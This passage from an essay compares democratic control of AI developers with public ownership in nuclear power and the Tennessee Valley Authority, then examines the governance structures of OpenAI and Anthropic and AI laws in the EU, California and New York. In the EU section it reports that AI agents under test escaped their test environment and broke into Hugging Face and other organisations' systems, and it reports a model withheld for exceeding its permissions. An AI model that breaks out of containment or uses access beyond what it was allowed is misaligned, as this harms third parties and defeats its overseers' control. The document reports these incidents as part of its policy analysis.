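
Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, mostly for foreign policy reasons. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, and the country did not urgently need the electricity. Republicans on the Joint Committee had long favoured private ownership, according to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts*. The committee's Democrats wanted the government to do more. In 1956 two of them, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed a bill for the AEC to build six pilot plants of different designs, but Congress narrowly rejected it.

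The result was a mixture of public and private ownership. Utilities could build and own reactors under an AEC licence, while the government owned the fuel, leased it to them and paid for some of the research. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel as well. Utilities had until mid-1973 to take over the fuel they had leased, though they still needed a licence to possess it.

| Period | Owner of power reactors | Owner of their fuel | Safety regulator |
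|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1954 | Federal government | Federal government | The AEC, for its own facilities |
| 1954–1964 | Mostly utilities, under licence | Federal government | The AEC, which also promoted the industry |
| 1964–1974 | Utilities, under licence | Utilities, in stages | The AEC, which also promoted the industry |
| From 1975 | Utilities, under licence | Utilities | An independent commission |

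The 1954 act required the AEC to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not do all three. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry. The following year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite reservations from its own panel of safety experts.

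The Joint Committee objected, and in 1957 Congress made the panel's reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. This let outsiders take part in decisions that had been closed to them. But the AEC still withheld a good deal. In 1957 it published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A revision in 1964 and 1965 put the figure as high as 45,000, and the AEC did not publish it until 1973, when campaigners threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Private companies owned the reactors by then, but a public agency had withheld the estimate.

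Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and divided its work between two new agencies. One took over research and weapons, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over licensing (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traces its founding to widespread criticism that the AEC had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated the industry. The reorganization did not change who owned any reactor. The Joint Committee lost its powers soon afterwards and closed in 1977, a year after the campaign group Common Cause had called it a "huckster" for the nuclear industry.

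These changes suggest that capture can have sources other than private owners. The AEC and the committee believed in nuclear power before there was an industry to lobby them, and for much of their history the committee pressed the AEC to go faster. The changes also suggest that a public owner needs a regulator. The new commission got authority over civilian reactors, but the agency that owned the weapons plants continued to judge their safety itself, so for some years the privately owned part of the nuclear industry had the more independent regulator. In 1989 FBI agents raided one of the weapons plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

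A separate regulator did not guarantee safety either. The accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned plant in Pennsylvania, happened four years after the new commission opened.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The United States has both public and private electricity utilities, which allows the two kinds of ownership to be compared. The largest public owner is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to control floods, develop a very poor region and sell power. It now supplies about ten million people in seven states, through 153 local power companies owned by towns or by their customers. Franklin Roosevelt also meant public power to be a "yardstick", a price against which people could judge what private utilities charged.

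Welton, Phillips and Luke (2025), in *Not Just Another Utility*, find that the TVA still does fairly well by that standard. In 2019 its residential rates were lower than those of more than half of utilities, both in the region and nationally, and its industrial rates were lower than those of three-quarters. In 2023 it got 53 per cent of its electricity from carbon-free sources, while the large private companies in the Southeast got between 20 and 39 per cent. It did much worse on saving energy, with efficiency programmes that saved 0.01 per cent of sales, against 0.19 per cent for utilities in the Southeast. Its customers' bills were above the national average even though its rates were not.

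The people who buy power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) have little say in how it is run. In 1959 Congress let the TVA finance itself by selling bonds, so it no longer had to request money every year, and Congress gave it much less attention. To satisfy private utilities, the same law barred the TVA from selling power outside its territory, a limit known as the "fence." A later law lets the TVA refuse to carry a competitor's power to customers inside the fence.

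In the 1990s Bristol, Virginia, won an exemption from Congress and bought its power from a private company, which cut its costs by about $70 million over seven years. The TVA threatened legal action, tried to take Bristol's large industrial customers and warned the town of blackouts. Bristol returned to the TVA in 2008, after prices elsewhere had risen. In 2019 thirty representatives and lawyers from local power companies met in Murfreesboro to plan what Sierra Club's *TVA, Hooked on Dirty Energy* calls a revolt. That year the TVA offered its local companies 20-year contracts that renew annually and require 20 years' notice to end. By 2023, 147 of the 153 had signed. Memphis refused to sign; it lies at the edge of the TVA's territory and could plausibly buy power elsewhere.

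Private utilities often have to reveal more than the TVA. In many states, a private company's plan for new power stations goes to a state commission, where opponents can demand documents and question witnesses. The TVA consults a working group of 24 invited people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. When it refused to hold a full hearing on its latest plan, non-profit groups organised an unofficial one. In February 2026 Steve Cohen, a congressman from Memphis, complained that the TVA had advanced changes to two fossil-fuel plants without public notice (*Congressman Cohen Calls on TVA to Pause Vote*, 2026). Unlike private utilities, the TVA is a federal body subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but it has refused to disclose the discounts it gives to industry, saying they are commercially confidential.

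Welton and colleagues blame the TVA's design for this, rather than public ownership itself. In 2005 Congress replaced the TVA's three full-time directors with nine part-time ones and a chief executive, to make it more like a company. But a company's directors answer to shareholders, who can sue or sell. The TVA has no shareholders, and most of its customers cannot leave. I find this explanation convincing for the last twenty years but less so for the 1970s, when the TVA still had three full-time directors, yet the Environmental Protection Agency had to rebuke it repeatedly before it would fit pollution controls to its coal plants.

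Presidents have had mixed results in steering the TVA. Joe Biden wanted all American electricity to be clean by 2035, but the TVA planned one of the country's largest expansions of gas power. Donald Trump had more success by dismissing directors. In 2020 he removed two over a plan to outsource 120 jobs, and the board dropped the plan. In March 2025 Tennessee's two senators set out next steps for the TVA in *America's Nuclear Renaissance* (2025), starting with an immediate application to build a small reactor. Within two weeks Trump had dismissed two more directors, which left the board without a quorum. The TVA, which had been planning such a reactor for years, applied in May.

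Whether that counts as democratic control depends on which public is meant. The whole country elects the president, and the valley is a small part of it. In the late 1970s the TVA's chairman, David Freeman, whom President Carter had appointed, wanted to make the TVA a national laboratory for solar power and conservation. Local power companies fought him and blamed his programmes for rising rates, though rates rose mostly because the TVA had overbuilt nuclear reactors. A public AI company would face the same conflict on a larger scale.

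Despite their complaints, people in the valley have not asked for a private owner. S&P Global (2025) reports that more than 40 speakers at a meeting in August 2025 opposed what they saw as first steps towards privatisation.

### Towns, cooperatives and state commissions

Private utilities serve about 70 per cent of American electricity customers. Most of the rest buy from a municipal utility, which a local government owns, or a cooperative, which its customers own. Municipal utilities charge households less on average than private companies, but they also pay no federal income tax, borrow at lower interest rates and get priority in buying power from federal dams. In a 2005 study, the economist John Kwoka tried to separate the effect of ownership from these advantages. He found that public utilities had lower costs than private ones for delivering electricity but higher costs for generating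 it.

The clearest case of voters controlling a powerful technology through public ownership comes from Sacramento. The city's utility, a public district with an elected board, owned a troubled nuclear plant called Rancho Seco. Voters narrowly chose to keep the plant open in 1988 but voted to close it in 1989, and the board shut it the next day. The board then hired David Freeman as general manager, and he carried out much of the conservation and solar power programme that had failed at the TVA. California's voters were more receptive to such ideas than Tennessee's, so the elected board may not deserve all the credit.

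Such a vote did not require public ownership. Maine held three referendums in the 1980s on closing Maine Yankee, a privately owned plant, and voters kept it open each time. If they had voted to close it, the owners could have sued, because federal law leaves radiation safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In Sacramento, the voters' own utility owned the plant, and nobody was in a position to sue on its behalf.

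Electric cooperatives show that members can formally own a utility and still have very little control over it. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which supports cooperatives, found in 2016 that at nearly three-quarters of electric cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of members voted in board elections. At Pedernales in Texas, the largest, the directors in effect chose their own successors for years. After members sued in 2007, the cooperative opened its elections and meetings, and a jury later convicted its former general manager of diverting its money. Contested elections and open records gave members some control over the cooperative they already owned.

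State commissions can fail just as badly. FirstEnergy, a private utility in Ohio, admitted in 2021 that it had paid $4.3 million to a man who was about to become chairman of the state's utility commission. It had also put about $60 million into groups that served the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, who pushed through a subsidy for two nuclear plants. A jury convicted the speaker, and the legislature repealed the subsidy. Lindblom's readers would expect this kind of capture. A municipal utility has no shareholders to enrich by bribing its regulator, though its managers can still be corrupt.

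In some states, voters elect the utility commissioners. Georgia's voters removed two of the state's five commissioners in November 2025, after Georgia Power's bills had risen several times. The next month, before the winners took their seats, the commission approved a very large expansion of the company's generating capacity, mainly to supply data centres. Georgia's voters had more direct influence over a private utility than Tennessee's voters have over the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority, but the election's results took effect too late to change the decision that many of them cared about.

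A column in *The Blaze*, *Don't let DC or Wall Street kill the TVA's power*, argues that a privatised TVA with a regulated monopoly would differ little from a government-owned one. That may be roughly right about prices, but it seems wrong about closing a plant or changing a utility's purpose, as Sacramento did, because a private owner has rights in those cases that a public body does not.

### A TVA for AI

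In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Sung-jae Kim compares today's technology executives with Henry Ford, who also sought public support and promised general prosperity. During the First World War the government began a dam and explosives factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. In 1921 Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, and promised a city with a million jobs. Congress did not sell, and the site became the start of the TVA. The column makes the case for more government involvement in computing capacity, electricity and data, alongside proposals for non-voting public shares and golden shares.

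The Federalist's *Make The Tennessee Valley Authority Useful Again (Here’s How)* (2026) argues that the TVA's mission has spread far beyond what even Roosevelt intended, and that it has become too entrenched in the region's politics to remove. An authority responsible for computing, electricity and data would have at least as broad a mission, and would be even harder to cut back if AI became as important as its developers expect. These objections are weaker against a narrow public body, such as one that only rents out computing time.

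The comparison is also weaker than Kim suggests. At Muscle Shoals, the government already owned the dam and only had to decline to sell it. It had also built the whole nuclear industry before it let private companies in. But private companies developed frontier AI, so a government would have to buy or seize what it wanted to own. The TVA did make some purchases, such as a private utility's business in Tennessee, which it and local governments bought for $78.6 million in 1939. Anthropic's market value alone is now more than ten thousand times that, without adjusting for inflation.

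AI also changes faster than nuclear power did. A reactor takes years to build, and the AEC could license construction first and resolve remaining safety questions before the plant opened. A developer can replace a model within months, when a hearing like the AEC's would hardly have begun. Electricity planners are already struggling to keep up with AI. According to the Nashville Scene, the TVA's previous long-term plan did not mention data centres, and less than two years later the TVA had rewritten the plan around them.

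Electricity also reaches customers only through power lines. Congress could limit the TVA to the Tennessee Valley because towns outside it had no line to the TVA's dams, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot if their government allows it. A state that owned one AI developer could not as easily confine its customers or keep out its rivals. Users would avoid the TVA's worst fault, which is that its customers cannot easily leave, because a dissatisfied town could change AI suppliers in an afternoon. But a public AI company would also lack the captive customers who have paid for the TVA's mistakes, including the reactors it cancelled.

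Finally, AI engineers can resign and work elsewhere much more easily than people in the early nuclear industry could. In the 1940s, a physicist who wanted to work on reactors had to work for the government or its contractors, under its secrecy rules. Unless the state took over the whole AI industry or restricted where its staff could work, a nationalised laboratory would have to match its competitors' pay. The TVA has found paying competitive salaries difficult to defend. In 2020, Trump demanded the dismissal of its chief executive, who was earning $8 million. By 2023, he was earning $10.5 million.

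## Case reports: company charters and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Tennessee Valley Authority belongs to the public, yet its customers can hardly influence it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are private companies whose governing documents state a public purpose. At each company, a body that is supposed to put that purpose first chooses most or all of the directors. If this arrangement works, the public might get much of what it wants from AI developers without owning any of their shares.

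OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the company's stated purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, the public cannot sue directors who neglect that purpose. Only shareholders can, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A majority of shareholders can also vote to drop the public benefit status, unless the charter sets a higher bar. Protection of the purpose therefore depends on how directors are elected and how the rules can be changed.

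### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors. Microsoft invested about $13 billion without getting a vote on the board.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no details. Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

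The directors had a clear legal right to act as they did, and nobody outvoted them, but they lost because the staff could leave. Without its engineers, the nonprofit would have controlled very little, since Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to the models. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, so the nonprofit's decision threatened their money.

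The board might have done better if it had been better prepared. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and staff who had heard such things in November might have been slower to sign. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Still, a board that can dismiss a chief executive only with the employees' consent is a much weaker check than one would expect from OpenAI's charter.

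### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed a different reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft got about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors got the rest. The Foundation also got the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

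Its control rights are much larger than its income rights. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them. In return for not opposing the deal, the attorneys general obtained several further conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk rules would allow it.
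- The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and can attend all the company's board meetings.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These formal powers are strong, but when the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman was on both boards, so he belonged to the body that could dismiss him. The Delaware agreement gave the Foundation a year to find at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on both boards. Even after that, most Foundation directors could still sit on the company board they were supposed to supervise.

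Voters had more influence over this reorganisation than over anything else in OpenAI's history, because Californians and Delawareans elect their attorneys general. The two officials had leverage without owning shares, since state law makes them the guardians of charitable assets and OpenAI had started as a charity. A developer that had been a business from the start would have had no reason to ask them. Voters in these two states are also an odd electorate for a technology with users all over the world, and Delaware has only about a million people.

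The conditions may not last. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. They could refuse, but OpenAI would choose when to ask. Each official would then face the kind of problem Lindblom described, having to judge whether a developer on which so much investment now depends could be allowed to struggle.

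Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued to enforce its original purpose, arguing that Altman and others had taken a charity's assets for private gain. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The trial therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. It showed how much enforcing a charity's mission can depend on one rich donor, who in this case also owned a competitor.

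### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity, but in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a substitute. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, a special class that pays nothing but elects directors. The number of directors it can elect has risen in stages to four.

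Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. In October 2026 the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty. These trustees have more relevant experience than most politicians, but only earlier trustees and the company they oversee had any part in choosing them.

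The trustees have only indirect power over the company's decisions. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors they elected to do so, or replace those directors with others who would (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The company's registration statement also denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A trustee who objected to a model could advise against its release but could not block it, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can block a release.

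The trust has not always had its majority in practice, either. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. While the seat stayed empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the managers and the investors' representative.

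### Who can change the trust

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust gave shareholders a way to override it. A large enough majority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, to protect investors if the arrangement went wrong. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which calls the trust a "modest experiment".

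The trust's strength depends on how large that majority must be and who can form it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the effective altruism community, objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. According to the post by loops, the company's charter, as it stood before the listing, gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and the trust's share could become an ordinary one only if the trustees consented. Any power to dissolve the trust must therefore lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not made public.

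Anthropic's share structure changed again with its listing. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders would get extra votes for the first time. The resulting Class F shares let the co-founders outvote all other shareholders. Employees received Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

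If he is right, the people the trust is supposed to check are now the best placed to overrule it. Requiring both groups to agree is still a real obstacle, since the employees might side with the trustees, although OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive.

The founders' power starts to lapse if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. The trust would be the strongest body in the company, and its share has no expiry date. The public would have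 no more power to remove the trustees than it has now.

### Founder control at Meta and Anthropic

Meta is an example of founder control without a trust. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of the company but has about 61 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders have repeatedly voted by large majorities for one vote per share, and each time he has outvoted them. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 also had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter.

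| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who chooses those people | Who can enforce the public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Foundation's existing directors | Two elected attorneys general; large shareholders |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders can normally decide the rest | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic; nobody chooses the founders | Large shareholders |
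| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody | The company has no such purpose |

Control of Anthropic is less concentrated in one person than control of Meta. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Neither the founders nor the trustees can choose the whole board alone. But Anthropic's founders depend less on their shareholdings for control than Zuckerberg does. His votes come with his shares, so he loses votes if he sells enough of them. Each Anthropic founder could give away 98 per cent of his or her shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

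Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from one of the usual checks, an independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard, Anthropic has used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

### The listing and the cost of slowing down

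The listing went ahead on 19 November 2026. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83.

The suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, according to The Tech Portal. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom, which invested about $1 billion, already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and had offered to help finance it. These companies profit when Anthropic uses more computing power, so a long pause in training would hurt them.

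A pause would hurt Anthropic too. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, which is roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it could afford to stop for some months, and probably for a year. But a trust that wanted a pause of several years would be asking its directors to risk the company.

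### Income for the public, control for the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a public benefit fund and committed 5 per cent of its shares to it. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National. The first instalment was 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

How much the later instalments add to the fund depends partly on whether the company measures each 50 per cent rise in its value against the baseline or against the previous step. If its value triples, it passes four steps by the first method, and the fund could reach 13 per cent. By the second method it passes two, and the fund could reach 9 per cent. The board can decide to add nothing in either case.

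The fund holds Class N shares, which have the same income rights as ordinary shares but normally no votes, so even owning half the company would give it no more say over the next Claude model. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and so controls the money as well as the votes. Anthropic says it might give to charities or directly to particular groups of people, and has set aside $200 million to study the labour market. These may be excellent uses, but no citizen has a right to a payment. OpenAI's proposed 5 per cent stake for the government would at least put the shares under public ownership.

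Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and he promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America. At about $146 a share, this would cost roughly $10.7 billion, much less than Anthropic's fund. One advantage of giving shares directly is that a company cannot redirect shares people already own. But a single share would give a child no more influence over SpaceX than the child has over Anthropic.

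The founders have made a similar separation by pledging to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares, which would reduce their wealth but not their control of the company. This partly addresses Rawls's worry about the political influence of great wealth, although the donors will presumably decide who gets the money.

### Two decisions in 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that one developer's pause helps nobody if less careful developers carry on.

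This may well be right, but it was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and by 2026 keeping the promise would have cost far more. The company's rules let the board change the policy after consulting the trust. No outsider had a vote, although the promise had been one of the main reasons for trusting Anthropic more than its rivals. The trust's directors did not become a majority until April, so the episode does not quite test what such a majority would do. But it shows that the company could withdraw its best-known safety commitment without breaking any of its own rules.

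Amodei has since asked for more restraint. In September he urged the whole industry to slow down, and on the day of the listing he said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. The two positions are compatible if the company would delay its own unsafe model but would not hold back just to give society time. Anthropic would again decide which of these a situation calls for.

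The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The company gave up revenue from a new flagship model, which is better evidence of restraint than a promise.

The delay is weaker evidence that the charter works. If the Foundation's safety committee ordered it, the 2025 conditions did what the attorneys general wanted. If managers decided on their own, they may have seen a commercial risk, since customers do not want software that exceeds its instructions. A company with no public purpose might have done the same. A voter deciding whether to rely on the committee would need to know who decided on the delay and how often the committee had allowed a model's release against advice.

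The public does not always want a company to show restraint. In its dispute with the Department of War over military uses of Claude, Anthropic, a private company, was setting terms for an elected government. This pleased many people who distrust the department, but a company with other views could do the same for causes they would hate.

### Who can hold the trustees to account

Defenders of trusts can fairly reply that democracies often give power to unelected people. Voters don't elect US Supreme Court justices or Federal Reserve governors, but elected politicians appoint them, and Congress wrote the law that created the Federal Reserve and can amend it. By contrast, Anthropic and its lawyers wrote the rules of its trust. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 does not change this, since it only encourages them to set up an independent committee and use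 an outside auditor.

Courts can also hold a company to account, whatever its trustees think. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. But a court decides whether a developer has broken the law, and cannot tell it to work on medicine instead of advertising. Damages may also come too late. Anthropic's filing warns that a catastrophic incident could cause losses too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times.

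A legislature could make these bodies more accountable without changing who owns the companies. It could require Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, let attorneys general enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose as they enforce a charity's, or reserve some of the trustees' seats for appointees of elected officials. Reserving seats would carry the risk that R Street sees in any government role, that officials would appoint their friends. But the trust's powers would then come from a law that voters could change, and the founders and employees could no longer dissolve it by themselves.

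## Case reports: statutory regulation of privately owned developers

Legislatures in Europe and the United States have passed laws that bind frontier AI developers without changing who owns them. Such laws can give public officials the power to make a developer disclose what it is doing, to veto a particular model, or to direct what the developer works on. Disclosure and fines are enough for democratic oversight, but democratic control also requires a veto and some means of direction.

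### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, including those built elsewhere. Every developer must document its models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

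The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* puts the maximum fine for OpenAI at just under €400 million on 2025 figures, and reports that nobody in Brussels is currently considering a ban.

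So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. ZDFheute counts more than 30 requests. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal facts that companies want to keep private.

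The hardest questions concern AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case reported by Google, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems.

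It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in reporting the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions, so several legal experts think it does not apply. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission can stop Europeans from using a dangerous model but has little power over the company while it builds the model.

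By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter that Uuk summarises urges EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

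A full case usually takes months or years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The Commission's power also depends on the United States. When the EU's cybersecurity agency wanted to test the leading models, it waited months for access because the United States had briefly stopped their export. One EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that this dependence affects enforcement. European law gives the Commission a veto, but nobody knows whether the Commission would use it against a major American developer.

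### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in civil penalties per violation.

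Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause would have been lawful under these terms even if the pledge had been part of its statutory plan.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It covers similar companies, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to supervise them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature passed a much stronger version in 2025, which forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the fines.

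California's legislature had passed a similar bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it judged models by their size instead of how people used them. In both states, the governor rejected a law that would have made companies withhold a model, and the state later adopted one that requires them to disclose risks.

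### Who checks the companies' claims

A published safety plan is of limited use if nobody outside the company can check it. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits for harm. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier.

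The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a federal draft from June 2026 that would require each developer with revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its safety plan and whether the plan is good enough. It would report to the centre, which could revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence.

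The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, though. An auditor that missed a danger would risk losing its licence, but the draft would protect it from claims for losses caused by models it had audited. An auditor that found a violation could refer it to an attorney general, but the summary does not mention any power to stop a release.

| Law or bill | Information | Veto | Direction | Largest fine |
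|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, incident reports and the Commission's own tests | Yes, within the EU | None | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| California SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and faster incident reports | None | None | $3 million for a repeated violation |
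| Federal draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and compulsory audits | Only if a court grants an injunction against a violation | Prizes for chosen kinds of research | $1 million a day |

The fines differ far more than the duties do. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. A fine of $1 million a day would cost it about half a per cent of its revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. A state fine is therefore unlikely to change a decision about a major release, although a lawsuit might embarrass the company or alarm its customers.

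None of these laws lets the public decide what AI is for. The federal draft comes closest, with a programme of prizes for work on subjects such as chip design and making AI models easier to interpret. Furendal suggested this kind of instrument, but companies can ignore it. The Commission could ban a tool that screens tenants unfairly, but it could not require anyone to build a particular tool, such as one for screening landlords.

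### Attempts to override the states

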